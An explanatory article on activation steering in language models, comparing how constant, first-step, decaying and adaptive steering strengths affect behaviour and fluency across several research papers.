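# Changing the Strength of Activation Steering Token by Token During Generation

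## How a language model is steered while it writes

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining the model or changing the prompt. It adds a vector to the model's internal state as the model generates text. The vector represents a concept or behaviour, such as politeness, refusal or writing in Italian, and a number called the steering coefficient sets how strongly the vector affects the model. Most methods keep this coefficient constant throughout an answer. Since 2024, several research groups have varied it from token to token, so that steering can be strong where the behaviour has not yet appeared and weak or absent where it already has.

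### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop is called autoregressive decoding, and each round is a decoding step. Each token the software picks is part of the input at every later step.

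Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. In Google's Gemma 2 2B the list has 2,304 entries, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096; these are the two models that Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, steer. The state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it rather than replacing it. The running total is the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer on token i as two additions:

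h̃_i = h_i + Attn(h_1, …, h_i)

h_i (passed to the next layer) = h̃_i + MLP(h̃_i)

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token's state separately. Attention brings information into a token's state from other tokens, but only earlier ones. After the last layer, a matrix turns the newest token's state into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Each layer adds its output to the token's state, so a vector added partway through the stack becomes part of the input to every later layer.

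For attention, the layer computes three further vectors from each state: a query, a key and a value. To update the newest token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens available to it. A closer match gets a larger weight, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the keys and values of old tokens do not change when a new token is added. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

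A push at one step can keep affecting the answer in two ways after the pushing stops. First, changing a token's state also changes the keys and values that the layers above compute from it, which are stored in the cache and used by the model when it processes every later token. Second, the push may change which token the software picks, and that token stays in the text.

### Finding a direction and adding it

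To steer, one first needs a steering direction v. The usual recipe takes two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, runs both through the model, and records the hidden states at a chosen layer and token position. Call the two averages μ⁺ and μ⁻. The direction is their difference, scaled to length one:

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common. If both contain equal amounts of English and chemistry, these roughly cancel, leaving mostly the behaviour. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states.

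Zhu and Zhu build each of their concept directions from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), by Nina Rimsky and colleagues, used hundreds of pairs to average out the noise of any one pair. Researchers often read the states at the last token because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, attention gives that token's state information from everything before it. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, and sum the directions of the few features most active on the target behaviour.

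With a direction in hand, steering at decoding step t is one addition at the chosen layer:

h_t' = h_t + α_t v

Here α_t is the steering coefficient, or strength, at that step. A negative value steers the model away from the concept, so it would reduce toxicity if the direction points towards toxic text. A schedule is any rule that sets α_t for each step. Constant steering is the schedule that uses the same α_t for every generated token.

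Since v has length one, adding α_t v to the state raises the state's projection onto v (how far it extends in that direction) by exactly α_t, whether that projection was low or high beforehand.

The size of α means little outside its own experiment. Eshraghi and colleagues use −35 to reduce toxicity in Gemma 2 2B but only −4 in Llama 3.1 8B, with unit-length directions in both. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) scale the vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves a state by the gap between the averages of the two example sets. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) add a separate vector at every attention head, with a new set of vectors for each decoding step, and do not fix the vectors' length. Eshraghi and colleagues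 also adjust the state after each addition, rescaling it to its previous length and keeping its projection onto v between 0 and 40.

There is also the choice of where to add. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and then handles generated tokens one by one, so steering can act on the prompt, on the answer or on both. The last prompt token has a special place, because its state at the top of the stack yields the first token of the answer. Practice varies:

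- Activation Addition acts on the first token position.
- *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* has the vector at every position after the prompt and nowhere else.
- In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* it goes in at every position.
- Herbster and colleagues allow either all tokens or generated tokens only.
- Zhu and Zhu begin at the last prompt token, which they count as t = 0.

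"Steering every token" can thus mean two different things, depending on whether the prompt counts.

### The trouble with one constant

If the constant is too small, the steering is too weak for the behaviour to emerge, and if it is too large, the model's performance degrades (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*). In their mathematical analysis of a simplified model, the strength at which a given token becomes most likely also varies with the context.

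In one example, Scalena and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, in English, to name two types of desert biomes, and steered it towards Italian. At a constant coefficient of 1, the model gave a sensible Italian answer. At 4, it still produced Italian words, but they made no sense. A coefficient of 1 was about right for Italian, French and Spanish, but Chinese and unsafe answers needed a higher coefficient.

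Tuning the constant for each behaviour would take some work but would solve that problem. It would not account for changes within a single answer. At the first token, the model has only the English question as context, which favours an English reply. Ten tokens later, the context also contains ten tokens of Italian, and the model would probably continue in Italian without steering. A constant has to be large enough for the first token, but it then steers the eleventh just as strongly.

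*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises constant steering of this kind because it cannot account for how much of the behaviour is already present. Eshraghi and colleagues argue that many tokens already agree with the target, so steering them changes behaviour little but still moves the residual stream away from the states that occurred in training. This is called over-steering. Scalena and colleagues suspect from their results that it causes the loss of fluency at high strength, though they did not isolate the cause.

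Researchers have tried four ways of setting α_t instead:

- By position: a rule fixed in advance gives each step its strength, for instance full strength for the first few tokens and zero afterwards.
- By predicted shift: the software computes the next-token prediction with and without steering, and sets the strength from the gap between the two.
- By alignment: the strength depends on how far the token's hidden state already lies along v, so that a token lagging behind gets a push and one already there gets little or none.
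- By gate: a switch m_t, equal to 0 or 1, turns a fixed strength on or off at each token, often under a budget p, the fraction of tokens that the gate may steer.

The categories overlap, since a gate can use alignment as one of the signals for selecting which tokens to steer.

### Comparing two predictions

Setting the strength by predicted shift requires a number for how far apart two predictions are. Dynamic Activation Composition (DAC), the method that Scalena and colleagues propose, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an unsteered prediction P and a steered prediction Q over the same tokens x, it is

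KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. The result is zero when the predictions are equal, and it has no upper limit.

In a made-up example, the next token can only be the English "Two" or the Italian "Due". At the start of the answer, the unsteered model gives "Two" a probability of 0.9 and "Due" 0.1, and steering swaps them. Then KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 nats. A dozen Italian words later, the choice is again between one English and one Italian token, but the unsteered model already gives the Italian token 0.9, and steering raises it only to 0.95. Then KL = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95), or about 0.021 nats, because steering would hardly change the prediction. Exchanging P and Q changes the second figure slightly, to 0.017.

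### What the experiments measure

To judge a schedule one has to know how much behaviour it produced and what the text lost in exchange.

Most papers use another model to score behaviour. Eshraghi and colleagues run a toxicity or emotion classifier over the generated text, excluding the prompt. Their behavioural shift is the change in that score from the unsteered model, signed so that a larger value always means a bigger move towards the goal. Scalena and colleagues use the probability that a language detector assigns to the target language. Herbster and colleagues use a general-purpose language model to rate honesty and compassion from 0 to 100, while Zhu and Zhu use one to judge whether each response shows the target behaviour, and report the percentage that do. These scales have no common unit, so it is safest to compare schedules within one paper.

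The standard measure of fluency is perplexity. A scoring model reads a text of T tokens and assigns each token x_t a probability given the ones before it. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 23 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 23 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text, but it does not prove the text is good. The score also depends on which model does the scoring. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, which is older and much smaller than today's models. Herbster and colleagues use the unsteered version of the model under test and report the cross-entropy, which is the exponent in the perplexity formula, instead of the perplexity itself.

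Two measures that take less computation can be used to detect when a model has begun to loop. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. Rep-3 is the fraction of 3-grams in a text that recur, and distinct-2 is the number of different 2-grams divided by the total number of 2-grams. If each word is one token, "the cat sat on the cat sat" has six 2-grams, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. It has five 3-grams, and the last repeats the first, so rep-3 is 0.2 if the first occurrence isn't counted as a repeat.

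Ability means how well the model still does its ordinary work. It can be measured by accuracy on a benchmark, such as the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro or the mathematics problems of MATH-500, or by a win rate based on a judge's comparisons. For each of 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests, Eshraghi and colleagues show a judge model the steered and unsteered responses in random order. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the steered response wins, with a tie counting as half a win, so 50 means the two do equally well.

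Their figures for Gemma 2 2B under toxicity-reduction steering give a sense of the scales:

| Measure | Better when | Unsteered | Constant steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | lower | 23.0 | 41.2 |
| Rep-3 | lower | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Distinct-2 | higher | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Win rate, GPT-5 mini as judge | higher | 50 (parity) | 43.2 |
| Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | higher | 50 (parity) | 44.9 |

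Raising the strength can often produce more of the intended behaviour while worsening every other measure in the table, so researchers also need a rule for when to stop raising it. Zhu and Zhu pick the layer and strength that produce the most behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's ability score. Herbster and colleagues use coherence, a judge's rating of grammar and flow, and require at least 90% of the unsteered model's score with a well-behaved prompt.

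## How strength acts on one token and builds up over many

Rules like these find a strength by trial, raising α until the output gets too bad. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead derive exactly what shape the curves must have in a model much simpler than a real one. Their results cover a single next-token prediction. The evidence on whole answers, where each steered token becomes input for the next, is experimental.

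### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, each concept is a set of tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one concept. For example, a vocabulary of nine tokens might contain three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, such as aab or ABB, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another. The model has one vector h for each context, and a matrix W turns that vector into a score, or logit, for every token. It has no layers or attention. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data.

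The steering vector v is the usual difference of averages, taken here between contexts that show the target concept (positive) and contexts that do not (negative), and it keeps its natural length. Because W is linear, adding αv to h adds α times a fixed number to each token's logit. Up to a constant that the softmax ignores, that number is

M(z) = average of ln p(z | c) over positive contexts − average of ln p(z | c) over negative contexts

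This is the token's log-odds. It is positive for every token of the target concept, and zero or negative for all the others. Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, and the softmax rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

The results below for the simplified model all follow from this formula.

### The same push at two tokens

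If a vocabulary has two tokens, one in the target concept and one outside it, and their log-odds differ by 2, steering with strength α adds 2α to the gap between their logits. This multiplies the odds of the target token by e^(2α).

Suppose the target is the Italian "Due" at the start of an answer to an English question, and the unsteered model gives it a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A strength of 1 multiplies those odds by about 7.4, which raises the probability to about 7%. A strength of 2 raises it to 36%, and a strength of 3 to 80%. Some words later, the answer is already in Italian, and the unsteered model gives the Italian token 90%. A strength of 2 now raises the probability only to 99.8%. The same strength therefore adds about 35 percentage points at the first token but fewer than 10 at the later one, where no strength could add more than 10.

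This holds only if the push is strong enough. At a strength of 1, the probability rises by 6 percentage points at the first token and 8.5 at the later one. The slope of the curve is 2p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 50% and small near 0% and 100%, so a token that starts at 1% gains probability slowly at first. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "Due" only when α exceeds ln(99)/2, or about 2.3, because only then is "Due" the most probable token. Below that, it still writes the English word. At the later position, it would write Italian even without steering.

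With two tokens, too much strength does no harm, since 99.8% merely becomes 99.97%. The harm appears with a third token. Let "ciao" be a word even more typical of Italian than "Due", but wrong in this sentence. Set the log-odds of "Two", "Due" and "ciao" to 0, 2 and 4, and let "ciao" start at 0.001% at the first position and 0.1% at the later one. The formula then gives these probabilities for the correct word, "Due":

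| Strength α | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 7% | 98% |
| 2 | 35% | 94% |
| 3 | 61% | 69% |
| 4 | 25% | 23% |

Of these strengths, 3 is the best for the first token, whose optimum is about 2.9. The later token's optimum is only about 1.1, so a strength of 3 over-steers it. The probability of the correct word falls from 90% to 69%, and "ciao" gets nearly all of the rest. No single constant strength suits both positions.

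Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, the probability of almost every token rises to one peak and then falls as α grows, a pattern they call a bump. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest log-odds, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. A token gains probability as long as its M exceeds the average M under the steered prediction. That average increases steadily with α, so it passes each token's M at most once. The α at which it does so depends on the model's probabilities before steering, and hence on the context.

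They also prove that the probability of tokens outside the target concept peaks at a lower strength than the probability of tokens inside it. At strengths between those peaks, tokens outside the concept become less likely as strength increases, while tokens inside it become more likely. They therefore argue that α should adapt to the prompt. The same argument applies within an answer, because every new token changes the model's context.

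### Concept, quality and the limit of a very large push

The total probability of all target tokens follows a different curve, an S-shaped sigmoid that rises with strength and never falls. In the three-token example, at a strength of 4, Italian words get almost all of the later token's probability, but the wrong Italian word gets about three quarters of it. A score that measures only whether the text is Italian would keep improving as the text got worse.

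For quality, the theory uses cross-entropy on the training text. Near α = 0 its increase is

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² × (average over contexts of the variance of M)

The variance measures how much the log-odds differ among the tokens the model considers likely in a context. The loss has no linear term in α, so a small push in either direction raises it, and doubling the push quadruples the increase. In the two-token example, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is about 0.04 when the target is at 1% and 0.36 when it is at 90%. A small push therefore raises the loss about nine times as much at the later token.

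A quadratic penalty alone favours spreading steering over several tokens. If all contexts had the same variance, one push of 3 would incur a penalty of nine units, while three pushes of 1 would incur three in total. But the behaviour doesn't respond in proportion to the push. Under greedy decoding, pushes of 1 leave the first word in English. The quadratic formula also holds only near zero. Whether spreading is better depends on how many tokens in an answer need a large push.

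In the limit of large α, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest log-odds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a related limit for a real transformer. Each layer normalises a state before processing it, so the layers' own contributions stay bounded as the added vector αv grows. The sum of these contributions and αv therefore points almost exactly in the direction of v. The last normalisation removes the sum's length and keeps its direction, so the final logits depend on v and no longer on the prompt. If αv is added at every step, the model makes nearly the same prediction each time, and greedy decoding repeats a token until something stops it.

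### What eleven real models did

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. For each concept, they generated 500 texts that express it and 500 that do not, and averaged the hidden states of each set. They then steered every position of the prompt.

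For a given prompt, most of the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200 showed the expected bump, becoming more probable and then less so as strength increased. A few rose throughout. With a vector for joy, the favoured tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The pattern was less clean when early layers were steered, and many of the favoured tokens then had nothing to do with the concept. The tokens that took over at high strength were generally those with extreme log-odds, as the formula predicts, only when the vector was added at the final layer, after which almost nothing remains to transform it. At middle layers, where people usually steer, the curves kept their shape, but the formula no longer explained which tokens took over.

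Each concept curve was based on 32 completions from each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, marked whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly sigmoidal, though the appendix describes this prediction only as "more often true than false". Lying gave messier curves than joy, and some runs degenerated into strings of punctuation. The curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B rose, dipped and rose again, partly because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the early spike. The main judging rule accepted any related word, even in nonsense, so these curves measure whether a concept is present, not how good the text is.

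Cross-entropy behaved most consistently. On a million tokens of ordinary web text, it rose in every model as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths, as predicted. Steering with a vector for evil also lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions. However, cross-entropy on web text penalizes even successful steering, because a model that has taken on another tone will predict ordinary text less well.

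The theory does not give a good value of α for a particular network. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found that, with unit-length directions, Llama 3.1 8B needed strengths of 5 to 25, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, needed 100 to 250. The best value also tended to increase with layer depth. The paper attributes both findings to the length of the hidden states, which is greater in Qwen and grows with depth in both models. Adding a vector of length 10 changes a long hidden state proportionally less than a short one.

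### From one step to many

The effects of steering at different steps overlap because each one persists through the key-value cache and the generated text. With a constant coefficient, the tenth generated token is steered directly and also attends to nine earlier tokens whose states were steered. The architecture implies that the effects carry forward, but not how large they are.

Errors accumulate over many tokens even if earlier errors don't affect later ones. In the three-token example, the wrong word "ciao" has a 0.8% chance at the later position with a strength of 1, and a 5.7% chance with a strength of 2. If 32 such positions were independent, the probability of sampling the wrong word at least once would be about 23% at strength 1 and 85% at strength 2. Real positions are not independent, because a misplaced word becomes context for everything after it and may well make the next mistake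 more likely.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much strength a model tolerates at different positions. For each way of steering, the upper end of the strength range was the smallest factor at which a majority of cases began to come out corrupted, so it is a breaking point rather than a safe setting. The experiments used a difference-of-means vector on the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, with answers capped at 32 tokens. A judge model labeled each output as normal, showing the concept, or corrupted, and it agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 outputs.

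| Steered positions | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

Going from steering only the last prompt token to steering all tokens cuts the limit by a factor of about 17 in Gemma and 27 in Llama. The second row suggests that the effects of steering each token don't simply add up. If every steered token contributed equally, steering up to 32 output tokens should have lowered the limit far below that for one token, but the limit didn't drop at all. Steering the whole prompt lowered it by a factor of 10 or 16.

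So the effect depends on which tokens are steered, not only on how many. One possibility is that steering the output leaves the question intact in the cache, where every new token can attend to it, while steering the whole prompt distorts the question itself. Gao and colleagues did not test this. The limits are also round numbers chosen to set up other experiments, and the answers were very short, so a longer output might well break at a lower strength. Still, other methods show a similar tradeoff between the number of steered tokens and the strength. Methods that stop steering early can use a stronger push, and under a token budget the best strength rises as the budget shrinks.

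When Gao and colleagues raised the strength at fixed positions, the share of outputs showing the concept rose to a peak and then fell, while the share of corrupted outputs kept climbing. This does not necessarily contradict the S-curves, because the two studies judged outputs differently. Gao and colleagues put corrupted text in its own category, whereas the rule that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used would still count it as showing the concept if it contained a related word.

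The best strength also varied between prompts and was hard to predict. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of prompts for the same concept to test whether prompts whose hidden states had to move in similar directions also needed similar strengths for the concept to appear. Across 100 concepts, they found almost no correlation (−0.034). For each prompt, they also split the steering vector into a part along the direction that the prompt needed and a part at right angles to it. Shrinking the second part delayed the corruption but also delayed the concept. This suggests that a cleaner vector doesn't remove the need to choose a strength.

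### When the push arrives

Klerings and colleagues studied the timing of steering using grammar, where success is easy to see. They steered tense (past, present or future) and aspect (whether an event is simple, ongoing or completed). The models had to write a random sentence, repeat a sentence after two examples of repetition, or convert a sentence to another tense or aspect after similar examples. In the main experiments, they steered the newest token at every generation step with a constant strength, and searched for the best layer and strength.

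An output counted as a success if it showed the target feature and wasn't degenerate, which ruled out sentences without a verb and texts full of repetition. In random sentences, the success rate for tense was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen, and for aspect it was 66% and 51%. In the tasks with examples, where the context works against the steering, the success rate was 73% in the best setting and 18% in the worst. The steering had to overcome a strong prediction there, much as in the 1% case above.

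Successful steering also had side effects. When asked for a single sentence, unsteered Llama described a sunset over the ocean. When steered towards the present tense, it used the right tense but changed the topic, introducing itself as a 25-year-old woman who had been a vegetarian for ten years. The average similarity between steered and unsteered outputs on BERTScore (a measure of closeness in meaning) was lowest in the random-sentence task, at 0.56, compared with 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for conversion. Steering one grammatical feature often changed the other too, although their directions were almost at right angles.

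Increasing the total amount of steering did not help. Also subtracting the direction of the original tense or aspect at full strength lowered the success rate by an average of 4 points in Llama and 12.5 in Qwen. Subtracting only as much of that direction as the hidden state contained mostly restored the success rate. This variant already sets part of its strength token by token, because the amount it subtracts depends on the current hidden state.

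To study location and duration, they steered particular tokens and compared the results by hand. In one case Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." while they steered it towards the past:

| Where the push was applied | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Newest token at every generation step | It was a day … |
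| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |

The order of decoding explains most of this. The model predicts the verb from its state at the preceding token, "It", so steering there can turn "is" into "was". Steering at "is" comes too late because the model has already generated that word. Steering at the last prompt token affects the choice of "It", which is the same in either tense. Steering at every step did produce "was", but the steering that continued after it moved the sentence off the topic of snow.

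In the case study, steering during generation worked in both tasks with examples, while steering the prompt worked only for repetition. Steering that came late or lasted too long could cause changes of topic and degenerate text. In a separate check, sampling instead of greedy decoding did not reliably prevent the degeneration. The case study covers only two target tenses and three examples per task, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It also relied on part-of-speech labels to find the right positions, and the verb's position isn't known in advance when a model is generating a new sentence.

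## Schedules fixed in advance: constant, first-step and decaying strength

Schedules based on position use no information about the text that the model is writing, so a researcher can write down every value before generation starts. Let t = 0 be the step that produces the first token of the answer, and let c be the strength at that step. The basic schedules are then:

- Constant: α_t = c at every step.
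- First step only: α_0 = c, and α_t = 0 afterwards.
- Linear decay over M tokens: α_t = c (1 − t/(M − 1)).
- Exponential decay: α_t = c e^(−t/τ), where τ is a number of tokens.

Linear decay lowers the strength to zero at the last planned token. Exponential decay lowers it to 37% of its starting value after τ tokens and 14% after 2τ, but never to zero. Zhu and Zhu use both schedules as baselines for a method that stops steering after a few tokens. They set τ to 128, so under exponential decay the strength halves about every 89 tokens.

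Decay is meant to prevent over-steering late in an answer, when the tokens already written favour the behaviour.

### How much steering an answer gets

With c = 2 and M = 5, linear decay gives strengths of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 5. A constant strength of 2 adds up to 10 over the same five tokens. If decay from 2 does less harm than a constant of 2, the reason may only be that it applies half as much steering in total. A constant of 1 is a fairer comparison because it also adds up to 5.

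In the simplified model of the previous section, a decaying schedule loses more quality than a constant one with the same total strength, because the loss grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small. The squares of the five decaying strengths add up to 7.5, against 5 for a constant of 1. This 50% gap shrinks to about a third over a long answer. Decay can therefore do better only if extra strength helps more on early tokens than on later ones, which is plausible when the prompt works against the target behaviour.

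The formula also depends on M, the planned length, but nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. If a researcher sets the decay over 100 tokens and the model finishes at token 20, the strength has fallen by only 19/99, or 19%. The average over those 20 tokens is 90% of the starting value, instead of the 50% expected over all 100. The steering was therefore close to constant, and a fair comparison for a schedule that starts at 2 is a constant strength of about 1.8. On a test set with answers of mixed length, the same schedule is nearly constant for short answers but decays substantially for long ones.

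If an answer runs past M, the linear formula gives negative strengths, which would push the model away from the behaviour. Zhu and Zhu prevent this by holding the strength at zero after M. Exponential decay needs no planned length, but choosing τ raises much the same problem. With τ = 128, the strength at token 20 is still 86% of its starting value.

### The first comparison

Scalena and colleagues compared constant, first-step and linearly decaying steering on Mistral 7B Instruct. They knew of no earlier work that had looked for the best way to apply a steering vector over the course of an answer. They tested three kinds of behaviour:

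- Language: 500 English questions from the Alpaca dataset, with answers that a translation model had put into Italian, French, Spanish and Chinese.
- Safety: 500 questions from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions meant to draw out unsafe answers. They steered towards safe answers and, separately, towards unsafe ones.
- Formality: sentences for the model to rewrite in a formal or an informal style.

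They computed each steering vector from 30 pairs of prompts, with four worked examples in each prompt, and varied α from −1 to 4. They used a new vector at each decoding step, and these vectors generally became shorter as the answer went on, so even the constant schedule steered somewhat less strongly towards the end.

To measure fluency, they first let the unsteered model answer with the worked examples in its prompt. They then removed the examples, steered the model and computed its perplexity on that same answer. The perplexity gap is this perplexity minus the perplexity with the examples in place. It is zero if steering makes the model predict the answer as well as the examples did. A large gap can therefore mean either broken text or fluent text without the target behaviour. At α = −1, for example, steering with the Italian vector gave an ordinary English answer to one question and a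 gap of about 197,000.

First-step steering failed on language, where it achieved almost no accuracy on average. It did well only for safe and formal answers, which Mistral mostly gives without steering. The question about two types of desert biomes shows one way it can fail:

| Schedule | α | Start of the answer | Perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 1 | Due to the arid climate, deserts are … | 26.75 |
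| Constant | 1 | Due tipi di biomi desertici sono … | 2.57 |
| Linear decay | 1 | Due tipi di biomi desertici sono … | 2.33 |
| Constant | 4 | Deserto, il piùo, il piùo' … | 5.09 |

Steering only the first token worked on that token, and the model wrote the Italian "Due". But "Due" is also an English word, and with an English question before it and no more steering, the model continued with "to the arid climate". The first-step answer is good English and has the largest gap in the table, far larger than that of the nonsense in the last row.

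Increasing the first-step strength sometimes helped. In the appendix, the same question got a French or Spanish answer once the first-step strength reached 1.5, but steering towards Italian failed even at 4, and steering towards Chinese failed at 2. When Scalena and colleagues steered towards unsafe answers on a question about misusing a painkiller, first-step steering changed the opening to "To answer your question directly", but the model then gave a warning. The safety classifier rated the answer safe at every first-step strength from 1 to 4, whereas with constant steering it rated the answer unsafe from a strength of 1.

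Constant steering produced more of the behaviour as α increased, except where a low α already produced nearly all of it. Large values also raised the perplexity gap. Linear decay kept the behaviour with a smaller gap at the same α, but α still needed tuning for each behaviour. With decay, a high starting value was tolerable when the target was a language, but for safety and formality the gap at high α was still well above zero. For formality, even weak steering raised the gap under both schedules. Scalena and colleagues therefore computed the coefficient from the model's predictions instead.

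### Equal starts and equal totals

"At the same α" means the same starting value, so in these experiments decay also applied less steering in total. The appendix contains enough single examples for a rough check against the fairer baseline. Each row below gives perplexity gaps for one prompt, and the rows for the four languages all use the desert question.

| Target | Constant 1 | Decay from 2 | Constant 2 |
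|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.13 | 1.21 | 0.54 |
| French | 2.32 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| Spanish | 3.45 | 2.77 | 2.32 |
| Chinese | 18.05 | 8.86 | 6.17 |
| Safe | 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.48 |
| Unsafe | 1.85 | 3.49 | 5.74 |
| Formal | 36.77 | 38.02 | 55.02 |

In five of the seven rows, decay from 2 lies between the two constants. For Spanish and Chinese, where more steering brought the model closer to the reference answer, decay did better than a constant of 1 and worse than a constant of 2. For safe, unsafe and formal answers, it did worse than a constant of 1 and better than a constant of 2. This is what one would expect if only the total amount of steering mattered, not the shape of the schedule. Because the vectors are longer at the start of an answer, decay from 2 applies somewhat more steering in total than a constant of 1. French is the only row where decay beats both constants.

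At higher strengths, decay did worse than a constant with the same average coefficient. The appendix reports gaps for decay from 4 on five of these targets, and in all five decay did better than a constant of 4 but worse than a constant of 2, which matches its average. For unsafe answers, the gap was 5.74 for a constant of 2, 20.90 for decay and 133.52 for a constant of 4. When the target was formal language, decay from 4 and a constant of 4 both produced an opening that began "Upon having having having". Linear decay is strongest at the first tokens, so a starting value that is too high still damages the opening.

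Seven rows from four prompts are too few to settle this, and the numbers are not very stable. For the Italian example at α = 1, the appendix gives gaps of 1.13 for constant steering and 1.29 for decay, the reverse of the order in the main text. (The 1.29 is labelled as first-step steering, apparently by mistake, as is the 1.21 in the table above.) Still, decay's advantage in the main experiments could come largely from steering less.

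### A much steeper decay for mathematical reasoning

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used decay for another purpose: to get a model to reason step by step. The paper compares two sources for the steering direction. One is the usual difference of averages, here between prompts with and without worked solutions. The other is a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, chosen because it is active when the prompt contains worked solutions and not otherwise. With constant steering, such a feature often made the model repeat one word. Xie therefore lowered the strength at each step according to

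α_t = c (1/(1 + ωt))^k

where ω and k control how fast the strength falls. This is a power law rather than an exponential. After adding the vector, Xie also rescales the state to its earlier length:

h_t'' = h_t' · ‖h_t‖ / ‖h_t'‖

With rescaling, the push can turn the state towards v but not lengthen it. If a state has length 200 and is at right angles to a unit-length v, a strength of 400 turns it by 63 degrees and a strength of 50 turns it by 14 degrees. As the strength grows, the angle approaches 90 degrees and the state keeps less of what the prompt put there. Rescaling therefore does not prevent the collapse that the theory predicts for very large pushes.

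The starting strengths were 600 for Gemma 2 2B and 400 for Gemma 2 9B, with k equal to 3 or 4. The main text gives 600 and 400 as values of ω, but they only make sense as values of c, and the appendix gives c = 400 and ω = 0.5. With those values and k = 3, the first five strengths are 400, 119, 50, 26 and 15. The next table compares this schedule with the gentler ones over an answer of 100 tokens, showing strengths as percentages of the starting strength. The last column gives the total as a multiple of the starting strength.

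| Schedule | Token 2 | Token 5 | Token 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Exponential, τ = 128 | 99% | 97% | 86% | 70 |
| Linear over 100 tokens | 99% | 96% | 81% | 50 |
| Power law, ω = 0.5, k = 3 | 30% | 4% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| First step only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The power law is much more like first-step steering than like linear decay, although papers call both the power law and the linear schedule "decay". About 62% of all the steering happens at the first token, or 76% if k is 4. The power law also avoids the problem of planned length, because its strength is close to zero before even a short answer ends.

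Xie tested the method on four sets of school mathematics problems. The scores below are for GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, and SVAMP, whose problems are simpler. An answer counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which is a generous rule.

| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, SVAMP | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.8% | 39.7% | 22.4% | 64.7% |
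| Difference of averages | 13.0% | 42.2% | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Autoencoder feature with decay | 18.9% | 43.5% | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| One word added to the prompt | 18.4% | 44.2% | 51.6% | 68.3% |
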